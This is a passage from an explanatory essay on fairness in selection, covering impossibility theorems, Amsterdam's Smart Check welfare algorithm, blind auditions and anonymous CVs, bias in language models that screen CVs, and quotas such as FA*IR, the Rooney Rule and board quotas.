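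Khan and colleagues' way of sorting the criteria is doubtful. A calibrated score is itself a forecast, since a score of 57% means that 57% of the people who get it will turn out to be qualified. The theorems also apply to any difference in base rates, just or unjust. Breast cancer is much more common in women than in men, so the same conflict arises for an imperfect test, though the difference is not an injustice to either sex. But Khan and colleagues are right about gaps that come from unfair life chances. If better schools gave B as many qualified applicants as A, the employer could satisfy both parity and equalized odds.

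### Looking beyond the single decision

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022) that the dilemma comes from judging each decision in isolation. Reformers who may only adjust how a score turns into a decision have to choose between treating unequal groups alike and treating them differently. Green wants them to ask also what social inequalities made the groups differ and why a bad score does a person so much harm. They could then reduce the inequality or the harm, and the choice between formulas would matter less. Green and Lily Hu had made a related complaint in 2018, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that it is "mistaking the map for the territory" to call a clash between statistics an impossibility of fairness.

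A result of Chouldechova's makes part of this argument precise. Suppose that everyone marked as higher risk gets one penalty and everyone else gets a lighter one. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference between the races is then

(heavier penalty − lighter penalty) × gap in false positive rates.

In the Broward County data, among defendants who did not reoffend, the share given a higher-risk score was 21 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. If a higher-risk score meant 100 more days in jail, the Black defendants in this group would spend 21 more days there on average than the white defendants. If it meant ten more days, the difference would be about two. A court can therefore shrink the injustice tenfold without changing the algorithm. If a higher-risk score led to useful help instead of jail, people mistakenly given that score might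 even benefit.

Green's argument is weaker where the good being allocated is scarce. The employer with 600 jobs must still turn away 1,400 people, and it cannot do much about how badly they need the work. Reforms to schools and courts also take years, and decision-makers need some rule for the cases that arise in the meantime. Green's questions are a good way to find better options, but they don't help in choosing among those that remain.

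### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Officials in Amsterdam faced these choices when they built Smart Check, a program to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. They wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), first published in MIT Technology Review, describes the project. The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. They left out sex, age and nationality, as well as likely proxies such as postcodes.

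Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the following results for the first model. A person was "wrongly flagged" if the model picked them out but their application did not need investigation.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
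| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and on Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

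This criterion is closer to equality of outcome than to equalized odds, since it requires the same proportion of each group to suffer a particular harm. It does not give innocent people in each group equal chances of avoiding that harm. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants needed investigation. If the city had reduced the share of all non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to 13.7%, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for an innocent Dutch applicant.

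To close the gap, the team reweighted the training data, giving people with Western nationalities more weight among past cases that had needed investigation and less among those that had not. Before the change, the model had wrongly flagged non-Western applicants at almost twice the rate of Western applicants. Afterwards the two rates were almost the same. But among people who were flagged, the gap between the two groups in the share flagged wrongly grew. So did a gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked.

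The theorems rule out closing every gap at once, but a more accurate model can narrow the gaps in false positive rates and in precision together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the theorems when it describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed and concludes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. The model was biased again, but this time it was more likely to flag Dutch applicants wrongly than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to flag women wrongly than men. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems.

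The excess of investigations probably arose because the city set its cut-off too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may have contributed to the gap between the sexes. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in thirteen. None of the impossibility theorems predicts a reversal, so it would be a mistake to blame the failure on them.

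In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on advice from the consultancy Deloitte. The project manager had wanted another year to improve the model. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but still describes it as fairer than caseworkers on almost all sensitive characteristics and better at judging which applications to investigate.

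Some critics had rejected the project long before the pilot, for reasons much like Green's. In 2022, a council that represents welfare recipients told the city that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. The mistakes of such an algorithm would do far less harm, because it would offer people help by mistake rather than investigate them.

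Stopping the pilot did not make the process fair. The city went back to caseworkers, who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

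## Blind screening

Blind screening means hiding traits such as sex, age and nationality from whoever makes a decision, so that nobody can act on them. Amsterdam's engineers left these three traits out of Smart Check, but the program still wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. Employers had tried blind screening on human judges, with very mixed results, long before anyone tried it on programs.

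### Formal equality of opportunity

Blind screening serves the ideal of careers open to talents, which philosophers also call *formal equality of opportunity*. An evaluator who does not know a candidate's sex cannot hold it against her. The method is also attractive because people can agree to it without first agreeing on what share of the jobs each group should have.

Hiding an attribute does not guarantee formal equality of opportunity and is not always necessary for it. *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, by Castro, O'Brien and Schwan, shows this with two examples. In the first, a graduate school requires a test that is held only on a minority's religious holiday. The school never asks about religion, but most members of the minority cannot apply. In the second, an employer knows that members of a minority do worse on an aptitude test than their ability warrants, because they fear confirming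 a stereotype. The employer checks who belongs to the minority and adjusts their scores, which breaks the rule of blindness but judges merit more accurately.

Blind screening also does not correct for anything that happened before the application. Even if the warrior society had its candidates lift weights behind a curtain, nearly all the winners would still come from rich families.

### Orchestra auditions

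The best-known evidence comes from American orchestras. Until the 1970s, music directors largely handpicked their players, often from the students of a few teachers. Most major orchestras then began to put a screen between the candidate and the jury. Some also rolled out a carpet to muffle footsteps, or asked women to take off their shoes while a manager imitated a man's footsteps.

In *Orchestrating Impartiality*, Goldin and Rouse (2000) collected audition records from eight orchestras, covering about 7,000 musicians. In a simple comparison of preliminary rounds with no semifinal to follow, women did worse relative to men when a screen hid the candidates from the jury. Goldin and Rouse suspected, but could not show, that screens had attracted weaker female candidates. They therefore compared the same musicians' results with and without a screen. The table shows the screen's effect on a woman's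 chance of advancing minus its effect on a man's, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Round | Effect for women relative to men | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, no semifinal to follow | +11 | −2 to +24 |
| Preliminary, semifinal to follow | −3 | −52 to +47 |
| Semifinal | −24 | −50 to +3 |
| Final | +33 | −2 to +69 |

Every range includes zero. The result for finals is especially fragile because it depends on only about 28 musicians who played in finals both with and without a screen. Across whole auditions, the screen raised a woman's chance of being hired by about one percentage point relative to a man's, with a slightly larger standard error. One point would matter, since fewer than 3% of candidates win an audition, but the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

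Goldin and Rouse also estimated, from the membership lists of 11 orchestras, that blind auditions raised the chance that a new player would be a woman by 7.5 percentage points. This would explain 30% of the rise in women's share of new hires from 10% to 35%. The estimate was not statistically significant either.

The paper admits most of this, but politicians and speakers mainly repeated its statement that the screen raised women's chances in certain preliminary rounds by 50%. The statistician Andrew Gelman could not work out where that figure came from, according to The Japan Times' *blind auditions help women succeed* (2019). Goldin replied that it applied only to particular stages and to people who had auditioned both with and without the screen. Gelman's criticism is fair. It shows that the size of the screen's effect cannot be determined from this study, not that there was no effect.

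A later study, *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities* (Parodi, Périvier and colleagues, 2024), makes a better case. It examined auditions at 13 French orchestras between 2001 and 2021. In 1,339 performances from after the first round, the effect of a screen depended on how many women usually play the instrument, and this result was significant at the 1% level. The table gives a woman's odds of passing a round as a multiple of a man's, calculated from the study's estimates.

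| Share of women among the instrument's players | With a screen | Without a screen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Juries that could see the players preferred whichever sex usually played the instrument. With a screen, the other sex did better, so the screen helped female trombonists and male harpists. Parodi and colleagues think this is because a girl who takes up the trombone, or a boy who takes up the harp, meets so much discouragement that only the best persist. The screen made the juries more impartial but did not help women in general, so an orchestra that wanted more women could not rely on it for every instrument.

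### Anonymous CVs in France

A 2006 French law required employers to consider applications without names or addresses, but the government never enforced it. In 2009 the public employment service tested the idea in a trial. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon evaluated the trial in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015).

Firms with more than 50 employees could choose whether to take part, and 62% of those invited did. The employment service picked suitable applicants for each vacancy and then decided at random whether the firm would receive ordinary CVs or anonymous ones, which omitted the name, address, sex, nationality, photograph, age and family situation. The researchers followed 1,268 applicants. Minority candidates were those who were immigrants, had immigrant parents or lived in a deprived neighbourhood.

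Anonymity hurt the minority candidates. Their interview rate trailed that of other candidates by 2.4 percentage points with ordinary CVs and by 13 points with anonymous ones. The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, reported that a minority candidate's chance of an interview fell from one in 10 to one in 22, while other candidates' chances rose from one in eight to one in six. The hiring gap also widened, by 3.7 points.

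J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary by the research network that supported the trial, gives a likely explanation. The firms that volunteered were already more willing than others to interview minority candidates. They also gave less weight to gaps in a minority candidate's work history, perhaps because they knew that these candidates had trouble finding steady work. They could not make this allowance when CVs were anonymous, because they could not tell which candidates were from a minority.

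The government abandoned the policy in 2015. The trial was a good reason not to offer anonymous CVs to volunteers, but a weaker reason to reject a compulsory rule. Such a rule is meant to restrain the employers most likely to discriminate, and they had little reason to join the trial.

### The Australian public service

*Going blind to see more clearly* (2017), by the Behavioural Economics Team of the Australian Government, reports a similar result. More than 2,100 public servants from 15 agencies drew up a shortlist for an imaginary senior post from 16 made-up CVs. Only some of them saw the candidates' names and personal details.

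Officers who saw the details favoured women and members of minorities, so hiding the details did not increase diversity. The effect was small: officers who could tell applicants' sex were about 3% more likely to shortlist a woman and about 3% less likely to shortlist a man. The officers were also not filling a real job, and those who suspected the purpose of the exercise may have behaved better than usual. The French firms were filling real vacancies, so their results deserve more weight.

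Both trials suggest that hiding a trait helps a group if evaluators were using the trait against it, and hurts the group if they were using it in the group's favour. Goldin and Rouse thought that something like this might explain their odd result for semifinals, where juries that could see the players may have tried to advance women. An organisation that wants to help a disadvantaged group should therefore find out whether its evaluators favour or disfavour that group before it blinds them. An organisation that only wants impartiality has a reason to blind its evaluators in either case, unless the hidden information would help them judge merit.

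### Hiding criminal records

Evaluators can also replace hidden information with a guess. Many American states and cities have adopted "ban the box" laws, which forbid employers to ask about criminal records on job applications. Supporters hoped the laws would help Black men, who are more likely than white men to have a record.

*Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2018) tested laws in New Jersey and New York City that bar employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men, some before the laws took effect and some after. Where employers asked about records, applicants without one were 63% more likely to get a call, so the question harmed people with convictions. But among employers that had to remove the question, white applicants got 7% more calls than similar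 Black applicants before the change and 43% more after it.

The likely reason is that the box had let Black applicants without a record show that they had none. Suppose an employer refuses to hire anyone with a record, and believes that 30% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants have one. With the box, the employer treats everyone without a record alike. Without it, the employer falls back on its beliefs about the two groups, which may be exaggerated, and sees each Black applicant as three times as likely as each white applicant to have a record.

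The laws hid the applicant's record but not the name, from which employers could infer race. Hiding both would have prevented this particular guess, at least until the interview.

### Who applies

Blinding may also change who applies. In *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply*, Boring, Coffman and colleagues (2026) set up an artificial labour market online. Some participants acted as recruiters and earned more if they picked people who had done well on a coding test. Others acted as candidates and chose between applying and taking a guaranteed payment. Every CV listed education, favourite subject and answers to two test questions, and some also gave sex and age.

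Recruiters who could see a candidate's sex were less likely to hire women than men with the same CV. Blind screening reduced this discrimination and led more women to apply, while men applied equally often either way.

All the candidates then learned that a recruiter had turned them down. This discouraged everyone, but women and older people became much less willing to apply again after a blind rejection than after an ordinary one. A woman who can't suspect the recruiter of prejudice is more likely to conclude that she is not good enough. This offset part of the benefit of blind screening, but the people hired through it were still no less skilled and included at least as many women and older people. Real applicants may react differently, since the candidates were competing for small payments rather than jobs. An employer could reduce the risk of discouraging them with little effort by telling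 rejected candidates how close they came.

### Why deleting an attribute rarely blinds a program

The information in a protected attribute is hard to remove from a data set, even after its column is deleted, because other features, such as postcode, school or hobbies, can act as *proxies* for it. A learning procedure can find these proxies without being told to, because if group membership helps to predict the label, features correlated with membership will too.

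Suppose the employer with 600 jobs deletes group membership from its data but keeps postcodes. Nine in ten members of group A live in the north of the city, and nine in ten members of group B live in the south. Where people live has no effect on how well they work. But 78% of high scorers from the north are qualified, compared with 60% of those from the south, only because more northerners belong to A. A program designed to hire as many qualified people as possible will therefore take every high scorer from the north before anyone from the south.

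| What the program sees | Jobs for A | Jobs for B | Qualified people hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score and group | 500 | 100 | 457 |
| Test score and postcode | 466 | 134 | 449 |
| Test score only | 353 | 247 | 424 |

Deleting group membership but keeping postcodes gives B only 34 more jobs, whereas deleting both gives B 147 more. Keeping postcodes also gives high scorers from A who live in the south a new reason to complain, because they now have only a 32% chance of a job.

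The employer could delete the postcode too, but a real data set may contain hundreds of features that are each weakly related to the group. Suppose that 70% of A and 30% of B have one of these features. Someone who guessed a person's group from that feature alone would be right 70% of the time. With 11 such features, unrelated to one another within each group, a guess based on the majority of them would be right 92% of the time. None of them looks like a proxy on its own, and some may be good evidence of ability, so deleting them all could leave the employer with no information for judging applicants.

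### The argument for letting a program see race

In *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that blinding a program is usually a mistake, even for someone who cares about equality. They separate prediction from decision. A college first predicts how well each applicant would do, then decides whom to admit. If it wants more Black students, it should change the decision, for instance by setting a lower threshold for Black applicants. It has no reason to want worse predictions, and ignoring race can make them worse because the same record may mean different things for different groups.

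Suppose a college has 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Half of each group have high test scores and middling grades, and the other half have middling test scores and high grades. The table gives the share who would do well at the college.

| | High test score, middling grades | Middling test score, high grades |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% | 50% |
| Group B | 40% | 60% |
| Both groups together | 67% | 51% |

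A program that is not given people's groups learns the bottom row, which mostly reflects A because A is much larger. It therefore ranks people with high test scores first, even though in B, people with low scores are more likely to do well. If the college admits 50 people from B, 20 of them will do well if it uses the blind ranking, and 30 if it uses a ranking that takes the group into account. The choice of ranking does not affect anyone in A.

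Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues found the same pattern in data on American students at four-year colleges. They predicted college grades from the students' school records, with and without race. The program that used race ranked Black applicants more accurately, so a college could use it to admit more Black students, admit students with better grades, or do some of both.

In the hiring example, by contrast, the accuracy-maximising employer used group membership to cut B's jobs from 247 to 100. Both results are correct because the selectors had different aims. The college had already decided to admit a certain number of people from B, so better information could only help it choose among them. The employer had no such aim, and it learned from better information that high scorers from B were less often qualified. The argument therefore works for a selector committed to helping the disadvantaged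 group, or one that a regulator can hold to a minimum share. For any other selector, letting the program see race may make it easier to pass over members of B.

The same thing happened with human evaluators. The French firms that volunteered for anonymous CVs resembled the college, and employers that could no longer ask about criminal records resembled the accuracy-maximising employer. A ban on using race has to cover both kinds of selector, so it hampers those like the college while restraining those like the employer.

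### Looking at explanations

Deleting an attribute does not show whether a program still depends on it, so some researchers test for the dependence directly. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) compares the reasons behind a program's predictions using *Shapley values*, which divide a prediction among the features that produced it. In a simple program that adds up points for unrelated features, a feature's Shapley value is the number of points it gives a person minus the number it gives on average. The values add up to the difference between the person's score and the average score.

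A program passes the test of *equal treatment* if its Shapley values have the same distribution in every group. To check this, an auditor trains a second program, the "inspector", to guess people's group from their Shapley values alone. The auditor then measures how often the inspector rates a random member of one group higher than a random member of the other. If this rate is reliably above 50%, the program fails. The test has a practical advantage over equal true positive rates because the auditor does not have to know who was really qualified.

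The test can detect differences between groups that demographic parity misses. Suppose a program adds up points for exams and work experience. Members of A average eight points for exams and four for experience, and members of B average four and eight. If the totals have the same distribution in both groups, the selection rates are equal. But the inspector can easily distinguish the groups, because A's points come mostly from exams and B's mostly from experience. The inspector can also show the auditor which features revealed group membership. Checking only the Shapley value of the protected attribute would not be enough, since a program that never uses the attribute can still produce results that depend on it.

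Mougan and colleagues present their test as a better version of the liberal idea that everyone should be treated alike regardless of group, which they trace to writers such as Robert Nozick and Milton Friedman. Ferrara, a co-author, says that a program that fails the test subjects groups to different decision logic. This is doubtful, because the program in the example applies one formula to everybody, so two people with the same exams and experience get the same score whichever group they belong to. The groups have different records, and the program responds to that difference.

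The test is stricter than parity. Mougan and colleagues prove that groups with the same distribution of Shapley values must also have the same distribution of scores, because the values add up to the score. In the hiring example, a program that used only the test score would fail, because 50% of A and 35% of B score high. An inspector could detect this with enough applicants, although it would rank a random member of A above a random member of B only 57.5% of the time. Few people who believe in formal equality of opportunity would accept a rule that forbids an employer to use an accurate test whenever one group does better on it. The inspector is more useful for finding proxies, but somebody still has to judge whether each proxy is a legitimate ground for the decision.

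### Language models that read CVs

A language model reads the whole CV, so the candidate's group isn't in a single column that can be deleted. Researchers can still change only the name on a CV to test whether the model responds to the candidate's group.

The direction of the bias has varied. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) studied three models that match CVs to job descriptions by how similar the texts are. They found that the models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of comparisons, and women's names in only 11%.

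Chatbots asked to choose between candidates have instead favoured women. Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two suitable CVs, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, then repeated each comparison with the names swapped. All 22 models chose the candidate with the woman's name more often, across 70 occupations. Stating each candidate's sex made the preference stronger. When the models rated one CV at a time, the difference almost disappeared.

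When Rozado replaced the applicants' names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", assigning the labels evenly to men and women, the models chose the two sexes equally often. But most of the models also tended to choose whichever CV came first. Hiding names does not correct this, and the order of the CVs, like an applicant's sex, is an irrelevant reason to reject someone.

Real CVs contain clues to a candidate's group besides the name. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In simple tests, instructing the models not to discriminate removed the bias. This stopped working when the tests included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12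 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models could also infer a candidate's group from cues such as the college they had attended, and the models' written reasoning gave no sign that this had affected the decision.

Karvonen and Marks then tried to blind the models to race and sex by altering their internal computations. A language model represents a text as long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers correlate with race or sex. They located these patterns with a set of artificial examples and neutralised them while the model read each CV. The gaps in interview rates usually fell below one percentage point and never exceeded 2.5, with little loss of performance on other tasks. This handles proxies better than deleting words, because the model can still read the name of the college but makes less use of what it implies about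 race. However, a firm needs access to the model's internal workings, which it does not normally have when it rents a commercial model.

In these tests the candidates' CVs were equally good, so any difference in treatment was a mistake by the standard of formal equality. Real applicants differ, and some have gaps in their work history that are easier to understand if their circumstances are known. Blind screening prevents a model from using a candidate's background against them, but it also prevents the model from using that background to make allowances.

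## Quotas and their effects over time

Unlike blind screening, quotas and preferences require the selector to know each person's group, because their purpose is to select more people from a particular group. They come in several forms:

- A *quota* reserves a fixed number or share of places for a group.
- A *preference in scoring* adds points to the scores of a group's members.
- A *tie-break* favours a group's members only over equally qualified rivals.
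- An *interview rule* guarantees that somebody from the group reaches the shortlist, but leaves the final choice open.

A quota is closest to equality of outcome because it fixes the group's share, while an interview rule is closest to equality of opportunity because it guarantees only an interview. Tie-breaks and extra points usually fall in between, but their strength varies. A tie-break, for example, is a mild measure only if the test is fine enough that ties are rare. Suppose the employer with 600 jobs treats everyone with the same test score as equally qualified and breaks ties in favour of group B. It will hire all 350 of B's high scorers before anyone from A, so B gets 350 jobs and A gets 250. A quota of half the jobs would have given B only 300.

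Equality of outcome can justify a quota as the group's fair share, and equality of opportunity can justify one as a remedy for blocked chances. These justifications imply quotas of different sizes and durations. Equal treatment of all high scorers would have given B 247 jobs, so if the employer's only wrong was to hold group membership against B's high scorers, a remedial quota should give B no more than that. It should also end when the discrimination does. A fair-share quota would give B 300 jobs for as long as B makes up half of the applicants.

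Many defenders of quotas add that equal outcomes now will produce equal opportunity later. Chambers's argument that each outcome is another opportunity makes this causal claim plausible, but the claim could still be false.

### Minimum shares in rankings

Recruiters often read a list of candidates from the top and stop early, so a quota for the whole list achieves little if the people it is meant to help are all near the bottom. FA*IR (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from the German job site XING, where a search for economists returned one woman in the first ten results, although women made up 27% of the first forty.

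Their algorithm sets a minimum number of protected candidates for every position in the list. The minimum can be below the target share, since even a fair process produces uneven short lists. The algorithm compares the list with a series of coin tosses in which the chance of each toss yielding a protected candidate equals the target share. The list fails if the tosses would produce that few protected candidates or fewer no more than 10% of the time. For a target of one half, the minimum is one in the first four places, two in the first seven, three in the first nine and four in the first twelve, so a top ten can have only three protected candidates.

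Because every position is tested, a fair list has many chances to fail by bad luck. Zehlike and colleagues therefore lower the cut-off for each test until a fair list has only a 10% chance of failing at least one. For a list of 100 with a target of half protected candidates, the cut-off falls from 10% to about 2%. The algorithm then fills the list from the top. If the minimum requires someone from the protected group at the next position, it takes the best protected candidate left. Otherwise, it takes the best candidate left from either group.

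In one test, Zehlike and colleagues ranked the 1,000 defendants in the COMPAS data with the lowest predicted risk, as a court might do when considering pardons. Black defendants were 51% of the data but only 25% of the top 1,000. With a target of half, their share rose to 46%, and the largest drop for any one person was 319 places. In a test on German credit data, the algorithm raised the share of people under 25 in the top 100 from 9% to 15%, and nobody dropped more than seven places. The algorithm cannot determine whether such a change is justified, so its user has to supply a target from a law or policy and know that the original ranking was unfair.

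LinkedIn added a similar method to Recruiter, its search tool for employers, as Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) describe in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*. For each search, the program calculates the shares of men and women among all members who match the recruiter's criteria, and uses them as targets. If 40% of the matches are women, at least four of the first ten results and ten of the first 25 will be women.

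In 2018 LinkedIn tested this for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom got the adjusted lists. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number of positive replies did not change significantly. LinkedIn then extended the method to all Recruiter users. The test did not count hires, so it does not show whether more women got jobs.

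Geyik and colleagues consider their targets a form of equality of opportunity, because they treat everybody who matches a search as qualified. Targets based on all members, matching or not, would produce demographic parity. The hiring example shows that targets based on qualified people only approximate equality of opportunity. Group B has a third of the qualified applicants, so this target gives it 200 of the 600 jobs. If the employer hires only high scorers, 64% of A's qualified applicants and 46% of B's get jobs. The target equalises true positive rates only when everyone selected is qualified. It also carries forward earlier discrimination, because a search for people who have been directors will match few women if companies refused to promote them.

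### Reserving an interview place

The best-known interview rule is American football's *Rooney Rule*. In 2002 the National Football League, worried by how few head coaches were Black, began requiring teams to interview at least one minority candidate for the job. Firms including Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft later adopted versions of the rule, and in 2020 the league raised the minimum to two, according to *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term* (2020).

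Critics worry that such a rule replaces strong finalists with weaker ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, worked out when it does the reverse. In their model, a committee picks a few finalists from a large field. Every applicant has a true potential, and both groups' potentials follow the same distribution:

P(potential ≥ t) = t^−(1+δ), for t ≥ 1.

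A small δ means that a few people are vastly better than the rest, as in professions where a handful of stars produce most of the work. There are α minority applicants for every majority applicant. The committee judges majority applicants correctly but divides each minority applicant's potential by a bias factor β. The rule changes the list of finalists only if the committee would otherwise have chosen all of them from the majority. The committee then has to replace the lowest-ranked finalist with the best minority applicant.

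The simplest case has two finalists and a committee so biased that it ranks every majority applicant above every minority applicant. If the best majority applicant has an expected potential of z, the second-best has δ/(1+δ) × z, and the best minority applicant has α^(1/(1+δ)) × z. The rule therefore raises the finalists' average quality if

α > (δ/(1+δ))^(1+δ).

With δ = 1, the right-hand side is 1/4. If there are 36 minority applicants for every 100 majority applicants, the best minority applicant is worth 60% of the best majority applicant, while the second-best majority applicant is worth 50%.

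When the bias is weaker, the committee selects the outstanding minority applicants without the rule, so the applicants the rule adds are less impressive. The table shows how strong the bias must be for the rule to help, calculated from Kleinberg and Raghavan's general formula with δ = 1 and two finalists.

| Minority applicants per 100 majority applicants | The rule raises average quality if β is above |
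|---|---|
| 100 | 1.85 |
| 50 | 2.9 |
| 36 | 4.8 |
| 25 or fewer | never |

A β of 1.85 means the committee values minority applicants at 54% of their true potential, and a β of 4.8 means 21%. That is a great deal of bias, so the rule is much easier to defend on grounds of quality when there are many minority applicants. Having more finalists also helps, since a rule that raises quality with a given number of finalists still does so with one more.

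The rule can raise the average quality of finalists without usually picking the better person. With 36 minority applicants per 100 and extreme bias, the newcomer is better than the finalist they replace only 46% of the time, but the average still rises because the newcomer is occasionally far better. A committee that reviews its own decisions could easily conclude that the rule was a mistake.

The model's most important assumption is that both groups have the same distribution of potential. If worse schools had left the minority with fewer strong applicants, bias would have to be even greater for the rule to improve the shortlist. Kleinberg and Raghavan also model only the shortlist, and a biased committee can still reject someone after interviewing them. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term* considers the more hopeful possibility that a panel's bias shrinks over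 repeated rounds as it sees how good the people from the underrepresented group really are.

### Boards, village councils and universities

In 2003 Norway passed a law that required the boards of public limited companies to have at least 40% of each sex. Women held about a tenth of the seats at the time and 40% by 2009. *Breaking the Glass Ceiling?* (2019), by Marianne Bertrand and colleagues, found that women who joined boards after the reform were better qualified than their female predecessors, and that the pay gap between men and women on boards narrowed. This counts against the fear that companies would run out of capable women. But seven years after the quota took full effect, the study found very little benefit for other women. Those lower down in the same companies did no better, nor did those with similar qualifications but no board seat, and women's enrolment in business degrees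 did not rise. The quota achieved its intended outcome on boards without noticeably widening opportunity for other women. That may be because there are few board seats, and boards do not choose most of a company's staff.

A 2022 European Union directive set a similar target for large listed companies. By 30 June 2026, the under-represented sex should hold at least 40% of non-executive directorships or 33% of all directorships. Companies that fall short must normally prefer the candidate of the under-represented sex when two candidates are equally qualified. According to the European Institute for Gender Equality, women held about a third of board seats at the EU's largest listed companies in 2023, already close to the 33% target, but the share ranged from over two-fifths in France to about a tenth in Hungary.

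Evidence from India is more encouraging. India reserves a third of village council headships for women, and West Bengal assigned these reservations at random, which also makes the evidence stronger. *Powerful Women* (2009), by Lori Beaman and colleagues, found that in the 2008 elections almost twice as many women stood for and won unreserved seats in councils where the headship had been reserved for women for the previous two terms as in councils where it had never been reserved.

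Beaman and colleagues also played villagers a recording of a political speech, read by either a man or a woman. In villages that had never had a woman leader, men rated the speech lower when a woman read it. This bias largely disappeared in villages that had been led by a woman. Villagers there became better judges of how well women led, though they did not come to like the idea of women leaders any better. Their judgment improved gradually. They rated their first woman leader below comparable men and their second about the same as comparable men.

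California's public universities ended racial preferences in admissions in 1998, after a referendum banned them. In *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209*, Zachary Bleemer (2022) compared applicants from under-represented minorities with other applicants before and after the ban. Minority applicants moved to less selective universities and earned fewer degrees, and their wages between the ages of 24 and 34 fell by about 5%, mostly because of losses among Hispanic applicants. Some opponents of preferences had predicted instead that minority students would do better at universities that matched their preparation. Bleemer's results are good evidence that the preferences had improved their recipients' later prospects. Whether the preferences were good overall also depends on how much the students admitted in their place gained.

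### How a quota can sustain a stereotype

Voters' beliefs changed in West Bengal because they saw women lead. But a quota also changes how people behave before anyone selects them. Coate and Loury (1993) showed in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* that a quota can remove people's reason to become qualified.

In their model, workers decide whether to pay for training, and employers then decide whom to promote. Employers cannot observe training directly. They see only a test result and the worker's group. The two groups are equally able and face the same training costs. An illustration with invented numbers shows how a stereotype can still make itself true:

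- A trained worker has a 40% chance of clearly passing the test and a 60% chance of an unclear result.
- An untrained worker has an 80% chance of clearly failing and a 20% chance of an unclear result.
- Promotion is worth $10,000 to a worker. The cost of training varies evenly from nothing to $10,000.
- Employers want to promote anyone who is at least 75% likely to be trained.

Suppose employers expect most workers in group A to be trained, so they promote those with unclear results. Training then raises a worker's chance of promotion from 20% to 100%. That increase is worth $8,000, so 80% of A's workers train. Among those with unclear results, 92% are trained, so the employers were right to promote them.

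Now suppose employers expect less of group B and promote only those who clearly pass. Training then raises a worker's chance of promotion from zero to 40%, which is worth $4,000, so only 40% of B's workers train. Among B's workers with unclear results, 67% are trained, which is below the employers' threshold. The employers' beliefs about both groups are therefore accurate, but the groups differ only because employers expected them to.

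The government then requires equal promotion rates. If B is a tenth of the workforce, employers will keep promoting 84% of A and must find a way to promote 84% of B. This can end in two ways.

| Group B | No quota | Quota ends the stereotype | Quota sustains the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear results promoted | none | all | all |
| Clear failures promoted | none | none | three in four |
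| Chance of promotion if trained | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Chance of promotion if untrained | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Value of training | $4,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| Share who train | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| Share promoted | 16% | 84% | 84% |

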